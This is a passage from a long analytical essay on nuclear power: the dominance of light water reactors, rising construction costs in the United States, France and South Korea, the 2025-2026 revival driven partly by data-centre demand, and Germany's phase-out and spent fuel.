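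It is hard to say how far this reversal counts against Cowan. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that average load factors have risen in every decade since the 1970s, with the largest gains in the 1980s and 1990s. If a design improves because many people operate it, light water reactors perform better today partly because so many were built. They work well now, but we cannot tell from these figures how well heavy water reactors would work if utilities had built 351 of them. Load factors also don't measure cost or safety. Large reactors of the Chernobyl type, for example, averaged 81.3 per cent, slightly more than pressurised water reactors.

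Cowan himself accepted that nobody can prove light water inferior, because its rivals, like Arthur's steam car, never received comparable development.

Britain's experience is probably the best evidence that light water won on its merits. In the first generation of British gas-cooled reactors, hot carbon dioxide corroded steel parts, so operators had to run the reactors at lower temperatures and with less output. Dungeness B, which the government approved in 1965 as the first commercial station of the second generation, did not supply electricity until 1983. Cracks in the graphite later contributed to the closure of some second-generation reactors. Worldwide, 44 gas-graphite reactors have closed and eight remain. Britain had decades to improve the design, so inexperience only partly explains these problems. However, competing consortia built the early second-generation stations to different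 detailed designs, so Britain lost much of the chance to learn from one station to the next.

The Soviet reactor programme is the closest thing to a repeat of this history. The Soviet Union had no access to American loans or fixed-price contracts, yet it developed its own pressurised water reactor alongside the Chernobyl type. Pressurised water reactors now make up 24 of Russia's 36 operating reactors. This suggests that the design had real advantages. But the Soviet navy also chose pressurised water for most of its nuclear submarines, so both countries may have chosen it for the same military reason.

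The clearest weakness of light-water reactors is that they waste fuel. Nuclear Engineering International points out that the industry classes 96 per cent of spent fuel as waste, although other types of reactor could use it. This matters less when uranium is cheap, and the article acknowledges that discoveries of new deposits made recycling less urgent.

In a 1978 book, Irvin Bupp, who had worked for the AEC, and Jean-Claude Derian, who had worked for its French equivalent, argued that the industry settled on one technology too early and then scaled it up too fast. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* summarises their case. Their criticism could hold even if light water was the best design, because the industry would still have chosen it before it had the evidence. That seems a fair description of what happened, but the stronger claim, that a better reactor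 lost, remains unproven.

### Attempts to build other types

Light water's share is not shrinking. It accounted for 56 of the 62 reactors under construction at the end of 2024. By 2026, the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* listed 80 reactors under construction. The association records seven of the eight most recent starts, between 10 May and 10 November 2026, as light water reactors.

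Many of the new small reactors also use light water. Canada, which developed the leading heavy water design, started building a 300-megawatt boiling water reactor at Darlington in June 2026. Romania's two existing reactors use heavy water, but in February its state nuclear company made the final decision to invest in a set of small American pressurised water reactors (Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, 2026). The Clinch River project in Tennessee, which received a construction permit in September, uses the same boiling water design as Darlington. *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit* (Rowe, 2026) links the approval to rising demand for electricity. India, however, began building two more heavy water reactors in March.

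Among the other types, modern gas-cooled reactors have made some of the clearest progress. These high-temperature reactors use helium instead of carbon dioxide and still have a graphite moderator. China had the only one in operation at the end of 2024, with a capacity of 150 megawatts, and in November 2026 it started building a plant four times as large. Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* reports that X-energy has permission to build reactors in the United States that will supply a Dow chemical plant with electricity and heat. Light-water reactors are weaker in the heat market because their steam is much cooler. Nuclear Engineering International recommends that new designs gain experience in this kind of niche before competing for ordinary power stations.

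Sodium-cooled reactors have a longer record. They are usually fast reactors, which have no moderator and can turn the common form of uranium into new fuel. At the end of 2024, the world's two operating fast reactors were both in Russia, and they had averaged a load factor of 69.3 per cent over the previous three years. Four more were under construction in China, India and Russia, though the Russian one uses lead as its coolant. India's prototype is the only reactor in the world to have been under continuous construction for more than ten years.

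The main American attempt is Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Regulators approved construction in March 2026, and Canary Media's *TerraPower's novel reactor is a big test for the nuclear revival* describes setbacks since then. In September the lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project, and TerraPower said it would invite new bids for the engineering and construction contract (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that TerraPower still expects the plant to enter service in 2031.

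Molten-salt reactors are the furthest behind. They use liquid salt as the coolant, and many designs also dissolve the fuel in it. The IAEA listed none among the power reactors operating or under construction at the end of 2024. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a small experimental one from 1965 to 1969, and China started up another in 2023.

Fuel is one of the main obstacles for these designs. Both Natrium and X-energy's reactor need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, which light water reactors do not normally use. Russia was the only commercial supplier when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and TerraPower then delayed its plant by at least two years. In February 2026 an X-energy subsidiary received a licence to make fuel from this uranium, the first licence for a new American fuel factory in about 50 years, JAIF reports. Another company still has to enrich the uranium.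 Enrichment companies have little reason to expand before there are reactors to supply, and utilities hesitate to order reactors that may have no fuel. Light water reactors did not face this problem in the 1950s because the American government had already built enrichment plants for weapons and sold their output cheaply.

A new design also needs its own suppliers, while a company building a pressurised water reactor can go to firms that have made the same kinds of parts before. TerraPower announced 12 more supplier awards for Natrium components in September, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026).

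Licensing is a further obstacle, because regulators wrote many of their rules while light water reactors were becoming dominant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the detailed legal requirements set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make licensing especially hard for unfamiliar designs. That barrier now looks lower than the article suggests. In 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, and its third of the year for an advanced reactor. But TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate Natrium, and approval in one country does not carry over to another. Natrium began Britain's assessment process in June 2026, as World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026) reports.

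According to the magazine article, a crisis of confidence in light water would more probably end nuclear power in the countries affected than lead them to adopt another type of reactor. If that is right, a country may find it easier to stop using nuclear power than to switch reactor designs.

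## Why nuclear construction slowed as costs rose

Light water reactors prevailed over other reactor designs, but utilities did not have to buy reactors at all. In the United States, orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, about ten years after the design had become dominant. Construction continued for longer in France, where the state gave the industry strong and steady support, but eventually slowed there too. In both countries, newer reactors tended to cost more than older ones, although one would expect costs to fall if builders were learning from experience.

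### The American boom and the halt in orders

American utilities ordered 218 nuclear plants after 1953 and cancelled 102 of them after 1975, which cost shareholders and customers about $74 billion. The article *History of Technology Policy* (1995) gives these figures and blames President Carter, who reversed earlier policy in order to discourage the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates don't fit this explanation very well, because Carter took office in 1977 and every plant operating or under active construction in 1984 had been ordered by the end of 1974, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984).

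The decline in nuclear construction began before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor's core melted in March 1979, though the accident is the best-known explanation for it. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before the accident, but agree that it made plants slower and more expensive to build.

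Weak demand for electricity explains the timing better. American demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year for decades, doubling every ten years, but growth slowed sharply after 1973 and demand fell in 1982. Reactors took so long to build that utilities had to order them based on forecasts. A utility that built enough plants for 7 per cent growth and got 2 per cent would have about 60 per cent more capacity than it needed after ten years.

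Costs were rising at the same time. A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost to build without interest, as if it were finished in a single night. Brian Potter reports in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) that this was $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 prices, for American plants begun in the late 1960s, and about nine times as much for plants begun ten years later. In Washington State, the estimate for one group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility spent $2.1 billion on one reactor, stopped work when it was 60 per cent complete, and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

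That sunk cost of $2.1 billion did not save the project. Sunk costs did help to keep finished reactors running, because construction accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity. This is why the United States still got about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power decades after utilities stopped ordering plants.

American utilities have begun two large projects since the 1990s, each with two Westinghouse AP1000 pressurised water reactors. The owners of VC Summer in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the estimate for Vogtle in Georgia rose from an initial $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020. Vogtle's two new reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a total cost of around $35 billion including interest.

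### France and the Messmer plan

France had the central management and standard designs that American critics said the industry lacked. In 1974, after the first oil shock, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that the state electricity company, EDF, would order about 13 gigawatts of reactors within two years. EDF managed construction itself and bought reactors in large batches of the same design. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company, recalled telling engineers with a clever improvement to "put it on file, this will be for the next series". France eventually built 58 pressurised water reactors, which by 2000 supplied close to 80 per cent of its electricity.

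| Series | Size (megawatts) | Number built | Years of construction | Average time to build (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–79 | 63 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–85 | 65 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–87 | 67 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–86 | 78 |
| P'4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–93 | 90 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–99 | 126 |

Costs rose anyway. The energy researcher Arnulf Grubler made this finding famous in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), which called it "negative learning by doing". A longer version, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009), explains his method. Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he estimated the cost per kilowatt from EDF's yearly construction spending and the dates when work on each reactor started and finished. He assumed that spending on a reactor built up to a peak and then declined,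 used this to work out how much capacity EDF had in effect built each year, and divided the year's spending by that capacity. For example, if EDF spent 30 billion francs in a year when it did a fifth of the work on 20 gigawatts of reactors, it in effect built 4 gigawatts at 7,500 francs per kilowatt.

In 1998 prices, the cost of building French reactors rose from about 4,200 francs per kilowatt in 1974 to 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. The N4 reactors cost about 14,500 francs per kilowatt, roughly 3.5 times as much as the first reactors. Grubler tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the increase was always at least threefold.

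Better figures became available in 2012, when the French national auditors published construction costs for pairs of reactors. Using these, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, found that Grubler's estimates were quite accurate for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. Costs had risen by an average of 3.76 per cent a year, compared with 8.97 per cent on his estimates. Part of the gap may come from interest, which Grubler's total includes and the auditors' construction costs leave out. Koomey and Hultman, writing with Grubler, objected that the auditors had left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. At 3.76 per cent a year, costs would still double in 19 years.

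Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience within each type of reactor and rose when EDF moved to a new one. That result is less secure, because they had only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all increased together, so an ordinary regression could not separate their effects. However, *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) supports it. That study combined French and American data and found savings from experience only where the same firm had already built the same model.

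### The dispute over South Korea

Data from two countries could not show whether rising costs were inherent to nuclear power. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all the power reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, where two of them worked, concludes that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend". The United States was an outlier, and costs rose much less in many other countries. In South Korea they fell continuously, by about half in total. South Korea began by importing large reactors that foreign companies had already developed, and a single utility ran the whole programme.

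In reply, Koomey and colleagues pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from its own nuclear utility, with no independent audit. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues noted in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* that the original study gave the number of South Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. Some of these were still unfinished, so their costs were probably estimates.

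The critics' other main complaint was that overnight costs leave out interest. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt, its owner borrows at 8 per cent and spending is even throughout construction. With interest, the total is about $6,100 per kilowatt if the work takes five years and about $7,500 if it takes ten. The overnight cost is the same in both cases, even though delay is one of the main problems with reactor projects. In Gilbert and colleagues' own data on 180 reactors, more than 97 per cent of projects went over budget. The average overrun was 117 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for coal, gas and similar plants and 1 per cent for solar.

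Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answered that interest rates and financing arrangements vary so much between countries and periods that including them would obscure any trend in construction costs. They also distinguished going over budget from costing more than earlier plants. Both points seem right. Overnight costs, which exclude interest, are the better measure of whether builders are learning, but investors have to pay the interest too.

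A single real exception would show that costs do not have to rise, but South Korea's unaudited figures are weak evidence for such an important claim. The claim has some further support from earlier research, cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues, which found stable costs in Japan from 1980 to 2011. The safest conclusion is that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s, by amounts that varied widely between countries.

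### Why costs rose

Many American writers blame changing safety rules. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already under construction, so workers had to tear out finished work while other crews waited. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, auditors counted 23 changes that required builders to rebuild or add a structure or component. The owner had expected to open it in 1973 for $300 million, and it opened in 1981 for $1.7 billion. (General inflation between 1968, when work began, and 1981 would have taken $300 million to nearly $800 million by itself.)

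The Sequoyah case comes from Crawford (2021), who summarises a book by the engineer Jack Devanney, *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. Devanney mainly criticises the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. If "reasonable" means whatever the industry can afford, any saving a builder makes lets the regulator require more protection. Coal and oil became expensive in the 1970s, so nuclear plants could bear the cost of new rules and still compete. The rules stayed when coal became cheaper again after 1980, which Devanney calls a ratchet.

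This is a good account of why rules accumulate, but ALARA cannot be the whole explanation, because it is an international principle that France and South Korea also apply. Some of the American rules were sensible, since designers of early plants had underestimated earthquakes and tornadoes and greatly underestimated the likelihood of a meltdown.

France is the best test of whether regulation drove up costs. Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which French regulators acted independently of the government and the nuclear industry, so sudden new rules probably did not raise costs there. He blamed bigger reactors, the replacement of a proven American design with French components, and above all the N4, a design that was almost entirely new. Larger reactors made building sites more complicated and construction slower, though EDF had expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt.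 Most American studies likewise found that larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. American utilities had committed to large reactors before anyone had finished one, so they could not learn from the first before ordering the rest.

Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated a learning rate of minus 115 per cent across 107 American plants, which means that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs rose for all four of the standard designs that utilities had built most, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, and much less came from the reactor and other equipment.

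Workers also installed less steel and concrete per hour. The amount fell by about 14 per cent in American construction generally, and five to six times faster at nuclear sites. In one survey, workers at nuclear plants were unproductive for about 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way. At Vogtle and VC Summer, concrete work went 8 to 13 times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) similarly traces overruns mainly to civil works, the ordinary building work around the reactor.

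It is hard to say how much of this regulation caused. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the rising cost of the containment building (the airtight shell around the reactor) between 1976 and 2017, and attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting work. Potter mistakenly cites this figure as regulation's share of the increase in the cost of whole plants between 1976 and 1988, but the direct cost of the containment building was just 3 to 4 per cent of the cost of a plant. Regulation's share of the increase in the building's cost could be higher than 30 per cent, because safety rules also affected designs and workers' morale in ways the researchers could not separate out. For example, the AP1000 reactor has a cooling system that needs less action from operators in an emergency, but its steel containment shell is five times as thick as the older one.

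Safety rules, poor site management and constant redesign probably made one another worse, since late changes do the most damage on a large, badly coordinated site. Cheap gas became a strong reason not to order a reactor after fracking lowered American gas prices, but this happened too late to explain why costs rose in the 1970s. The Cato Institute estimated that new nuclear plants would need a carbon tax of more than $200 a ton to compete with the most efficient gas plants.

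The evidence for negative learning, in which costs rise as builders gain experience, does not imply that builders got worse at their work. French and American builders rarely practised the same thing for long, because the design, the rules or the firm in charge kept changing. Some supporters of nuclear power find the idea of negative learning absurd. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls it "an extraordinary claim", because people do not normally get worse at things with practice.

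### What happens when building stops

Once orders fall, increasing returns can keep them falling, just as they once helped them grow. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent learning rate, a firm's first plant cost 100 and its sixteenth cost 66. If the firm then builds nothing for twenty years and its experienced staff retire, the next plant may cost 100 again, about 50 per cent more than the sixteenth. The higher price makes utilities less likely to order, which lengthens the gap between plants.

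Suppliers also leave the industry. A company that makes parts for a reactor's safety systems has to document each step of manufacture, and many don't think the business is worth the trouble when there are few orders. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, builders could trace each safety-related circuit to the crew that installed it and the reel its wire came from. Skills like these are useful almost nowhere else, so a firm has little reason to keep them during a long break in construction.

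Lost experience contributed to delays at recent projects. At Vogtle, incorrectly placed steel reinforcement caused a six-month delay. At Olkiluoto in Finland, a poor concrete mix caused a nine-month delay. Flamanville 3 in France, which EDF began in 2007, did not supply electricity until December 2024. Its designers had received their last French order in the early 1990s. New designs also caused trouble at all these sites.

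France had tried to prevent the loss. In the early 1980s, EDF found that it had ordered too many reactors. Planners had forecast in 1973 that France would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. EDF spread the remaining work over more years to keep teams and factories going, and the slower construction probably helped to make the last reactors so expensive. This was a kind of treadmill, because the industry had to keep building to remain able to build, whether or not anyone needed the electricity.

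### The revival of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider ALARA, as Devanney had urged. The commission issued several construction permits in 2026. Faster licensing saves time before work starts, and stable rules could prevent some rebuilding, but these changes do much less about late deliveries, inexperienced contractors or slow concrete work. For example, TerraPower's lead contractor left the Natrium project after the company had received its permit.

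Demand has changed too, because AI companies want large amounts of steady power for data centres. They have signed many agreements, but these vary in how much new construction they involve.

| Buyer and date | Agreement | Needs a new reactor? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2024 | 20 years of power from Three Mile Island 1, closed in 2019 | No, a restart |
| Google, October 2024 | Up to 500 megawatts from Kairos Power by 2035 | Yes |
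| Amazon, October 2024 | Investment in X-energy and plans to use its reactors | Yes |
| Meta, June 2025 | 20 years of power from Clinton, Illinois | No, already running |
| Google, October 2025 | 25 years of power from Duane Arnold, Iowa, closed in 2020 | No, a restart |
| Meta, January 2026 | Support for two Natrium reactors, with options on six more | Yes |

Restarting a closed reactor is attractive because its construction was paid for long ago. The owner of Three Mile Island 1, which stands beside the reactor that melted down in 1979, expected to spend about $1.6 billion on reopening it, or $1,900 per kilowatt, compared with the nearly $16,000 per kilowatt it cost to build Vogtle. In August 2025 Palisades in Michigan became the first closed American plant to regain permission to operate. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen, and workers learn little about building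 new reactors by repairing old ones.

A long contract with a rich customer solves some of the problems that stopped orders in the 1970s. The utility no longer has to guess future demand, and banks may lend at lower interest rates. The high price may also matter less than it once did. The MIT Climate Portal cites a study suggesting that in some regions even a plant as expensive as Vogtle might cost no more in the long run than backing up wind and solar power with batteries. But none of this makes a plant easier to build. The companies in the table have mostly promised to buy electricity or provide early funding, and the reactor developers still have to build the plants.

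Most of the building has happened in China, which had nearly half of the 62 reactors under construction worldwide at the end of 2024. Roger Pielke Jr., writing for the think tank AEI in June 2026, reports that China's nuclear output has grown by almost 800 per cent in two decades, and argues that America's rising costs were a policy choice. In April 2025 the Chinese government approved ten reactors budgeted at just over 200 billion yuan in total, about $27 billion. If they average 1,150 megawatts each, that is roughly $2,400 per kilowatt.

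China and the United States have both built the AP1000, which allows a closer comparison. China's first one, at Sanmen, took more than nine years to build, almost as long as the first of the new reactors at Vogtle, so Chinese builders also struggled with a new design. In 2022 they began building more reactors based on it, while American utilities had no second project for Vogtle's workers to move to. This fits the French evidence that savings come from repeating the same model with the same firm. Cheaper labour and loans from state banks presumably help as well. Eash-Gates and colleagues caution that independently checked costs are largely unavailable for Chinese and South Korean reactors, though the number of reactors China has finished is easy to verify.

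## Leaving nuclear power: Germany's phase-out and the spent fuel that remains

American utilities stopped ordering reactors but mostly kept the finished ones running, whereas Germany closed working reactors that were cheap to run. German reactors supplied 29.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 2000 and have supplied none since 15 April 2023.

### From Wyhl to the last closures

Opposition to nuclear power began with local campaigns. In 1975, 28,000 people occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, in the south-western state of Baden-Württemberg, and stopped its construction (Clean Energy Wire, *The history behind Germany's nuclear phase-out*, 2021). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, about 200,000 people demonstrated in Hannover and Bonn. The movement helped create the Green Party in 1980. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 turned a majority of Germans against the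 technology, and no new commercial reactor opened after 1989.

The Greens entered the national government in 1998 as partners of the Social Democrats. In 2000 the government and the utilities agreed to limit each reactor's life to about 32 years. Each plant had to close once it had produced a set amount of electricity, so there was no fixed final date, although the last closure would have come in about 2022. Parliament made the agreement law in 2002 and banned new plants.

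Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats called this a "destruction of national property" and promised to undo it. In 2010 Merkel's government extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and the other ten by fourteen. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. Within four days Merkel had suspended the extension and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months. Baden-Württemberg, which the Christian Democrats had governed for 58 years, was due to hold an election that month, and the Greens won it despite the suspension. In June the government proposed to close eight reactors for good and the other nine by 2022, and over 80 per cent of the national parliament voted in favour.

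Foreign observers often describe Germany's 2011 decision to leave nuclear power as panic. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* attributes it to fifty years of democratic argument about risk. Both accounts are partly right. The 2011 law largely restored a timetable that Germany had adopted a decade earlier, but the same government had abandoned that timetable only months before, and the Fukushima accident had changed nothing about German reactors.

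Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 reopened the debate over the phase-out, because Germany lost most of its Russian gas. The governing parties disagreed, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz ordered the last three reactors to run until 15 April 2023, as DW's *Germany and nuclear power* reports. By then about two thirds of Germans opposed closing them, according to Appunn's *Q&A* (2023).

### What the exit cost

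In the best-known estimate, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this is the value they place on deaths from the air pollution caused by power stations burning more fossil fuel after the reactors closed.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open, so Jarvis and colleagues estimated it with a model. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would not have isolated the effect of the closures, because coal also became cheaper and wind and solar power grew quickly. They trained a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each power station's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, weather and the characteristics of the stations. They treated each power link with a neighbouring country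 as one more station. They then estimated the effect of the policy as the difference between a run of the model with the closures and a run without them. In the run without closures, the reactors met part of the demand, so other stations would have produced less.

The published study covers 2010 to 2019 and finds that coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), covered the years to 2017 and estimated that the phase-out reduced nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. It also estimated 1,100 extra deaths and 36 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and included both in a total cost of $12 billion. The published total is much lower, so the 2020 figures are probably best treated as provisional.

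The number of deaths is especially uncertain. In the 2020 version, Jarvis and colleagues valued the extra deaths at $8.7 billion a year using the pollution that power stations reported, and at $4.3 billion using measurements from nearby air monitors and counting only people who lived within 20 kilometres of a station. They called the two estimates consistent, although the first is about twice the second.

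The estimated benefits of Germany's phase-out are far smaller than the costs. Closing reactors reduces the risk of accidents and the amount of new waste. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) puts the value of these benefits at about $3 per megawatt-hour, or less than $200 million a year. The lowest published estimate of the cost, €3 billion, is more than fifteen times as large. According to the Toulouse commentary, many of the study's assumptions are open to criticism, but the gap is too wide for different assumptions to close.

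Defenders of the phase-out point to the growth in renewable energy. Graichen and Hein (2021), in *10 years after Fukushima*, calculated that nuclear output fell by 76 terawatt-hours between 2010 and 2020 while renewable output rose by 150. This shows that Germany did not run short of electricity, but coal use could still have fallen faster if the reactors had stayed open, as Jarvis and colleagues claim. Graichen and Hein accept that claim only if renewables would have grown just as quickly, which they doubt.

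That doubt is reasonable, because Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 per cent after deciding to close the reactors. Jarvis and colleagues tested it by assuming that, without the phase-out, renewables would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less by 2017. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that the main findings held up across such tests. The policy looks better over a longer period. The anti-nuclear movement helped bring to power the government that negotiated the first phase-out, and that government also passed the Renewable Energy Act of 2000, which guaranteed payments to producers of wind and solar power. But the Act was already in force in 2011, so keeping the reactors then would not have undone it.

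Another objection is that the European Union caps total emissions from its power stations, so extra emissions in Germany should lead to lower emissions elsewhere. This weakens the climate part of the estimate, but that part was only $1.8 billion of the $12 billion in the 2020 version.

Other estimates differ widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (2025) attributes 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and 5,800 deaths to the exit, while *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, gives 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* shows that a widely quoted study by Jan Emblemsvåg counted some costs twice. The study added €309 billion of subsidies for renewables to the €387 billion spent on them, although the subsidies had helped to pay for that spending.

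Defenders also argue that an average cost does not capture what an accident means. About 120,000 people had to leave their homes after Fukushima, and 25,000 of them still could not return when Oeko-Institut's *A twilight technology* appeared. People often pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. It is harder to justify a cost fifteen times the average loss when that cost includes other people's deaths from coal smoke. Those deaths are difficult to trace to any one power station, and Deschenes suggests that this helps to explain why 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out in 2015.

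### Why Germany could stop

The four companies that owned Germany's reactors also owned many coal and gas plants. The 2020 version of the study estimated that operating profits from nuclear power fell by $1.6 billion a year, while those from coal rose by about $0.7 billion. The owners opposed the phase-out, but they had less to lose than companies with only reactors. Coal had much stronger support. Appunn notes that coal mining had been part of life in several German states for 200 years and that miners had considerable political influence. Germany therefore gave up nuclear power before coal, even though coal did more harm.

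AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) is a case study of nuclear power as a technology that some countries turned down. It concludes from such decisions that technological development is not inevitable. Its figures for Germany come from the 2020 version of the study, so they probably overstate the cost. Italy is its other main European example. In 1987, after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70 to 80 per cent on each. Italy had shut its four plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but in 2011, three months after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan.

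These countries stopped using reactors at home, which is easier than ending a technology everywhere. They could still import electricity, including French nuclear electricity, and burn fossil fuels. Both made their final decisions soon after an accident abroad, so it is hard to know what they would have chosen if it had not happened.

### Countries that changed their minds

Several countries have since started to reverse their phase-outs. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. According to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Atomkraft*, the government has now halted the dismantling of all the country's reactors and wants to take them over from their owner, Engie. Critics fear that the reactors will be unsafe and cost billions of euros. In October 2026 Belgium chaired a meeting of an alliance of 15 EU countries that promote nuclear power. The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance*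 (2026) lists Italy among the members.

Taiwan shut its last reactor in 2025. On 28 November 2026, a majority of voters chose to scrap the policy behind the closure. nuclear-news' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026) reports that the plant is being refurbished and could restart in two years. In Spain, parties that favour nuclear power look set to lead, and Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) presents Germany as the big open question.

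In June 2026 a group of former plant managers and other specialists told the German government that restarting reactors was "a technically feasible and sensible option" (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). Appunn reports that the utilities had argued the opposite in 2023, saying that licences were about to expire and would be hard to get back, that they had ended contracts with suppliers and moved staff to other jobs, and that there was not enough fuel left. Both sides had an interest in their answer, since the managers had spent their careers in the industry and the utilities had settled their compensation claims and wanted certainty.

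Most of these obstacles could be overcome with time and money. Parliament could change the law, a factory could make new fuel and the owners could train new operators. Dismantling is harder to reverse. Once workers have cut up the pipes, pumps and steam generators that carry heat out of the core, a restart requires rebuilding part of the plant. If they have also cut up the reactor vessel, it amounts to building a new one. Demolition crews brought down the cooling towers at Grafenrheinfeld in 2024 and at Gundremmingen in 2025. Japan also shut all its reactors after Fukushima, but left many intact and has restarted some. Each year of dismantling makes a return more expensive, so an exit can become locked in too. That is why Belgium's government stopped the dismantling before it had settled who would own the reactors.

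### What spent fuel is

Spent fuel remains after a reactor closes. A fuel assembly, a bundle of metal tubes filled with uranium pellets, spends about four or five years in a light water reactor. When it comes out, about 95 per cent of the fuel is still uranium and about 1 per cent is plutonium, which forms when the most common kind of uranium absorbs neutrons. The rest is mostly fission products, the fragments of split atoms.

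Many of these atoms are unstable and keep giving off radiation and heat after the chain reaction stops. Operators cannot turn this off. The reactors running at Fukushima shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but their cores melted because the tsunami disabled the pumps that should have carried away the remaining heat. The heat from the unstable atoms falls quickly at first and then very slowly.

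| Time since the fuel left the reactor | Approximate heat from one tonne |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 kilowatts |
| 10 years | 1 to 2 kilowatts |
| 100 years | 0.3 kilowatts |
| 1,000 years | 0.05 kilowatts |

For the first few years, operators keep spent fuel in deep pools of water. They can then move it to thick steel or concrete casks, which need only the surrounding air for cooling. The radiation remains dangerous much longer. Ten years after leaving the reactor, an unshielded assembly would still give a person beside it a fatal dose within minutes.

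Most of this early radiation comes from fission products such as caesium-137, which has a half-life of 30 years. After 300 years, or ten half-lives, only about a thousandth is left. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so the same reduction takes 240,000 years. Plutonium does little harm through even a sheet of paper, but it is very dangerous to inhale. After several centuries, therefore, the main concern is that the material might escape into water or air, rather than that someone might stand near the fuel.

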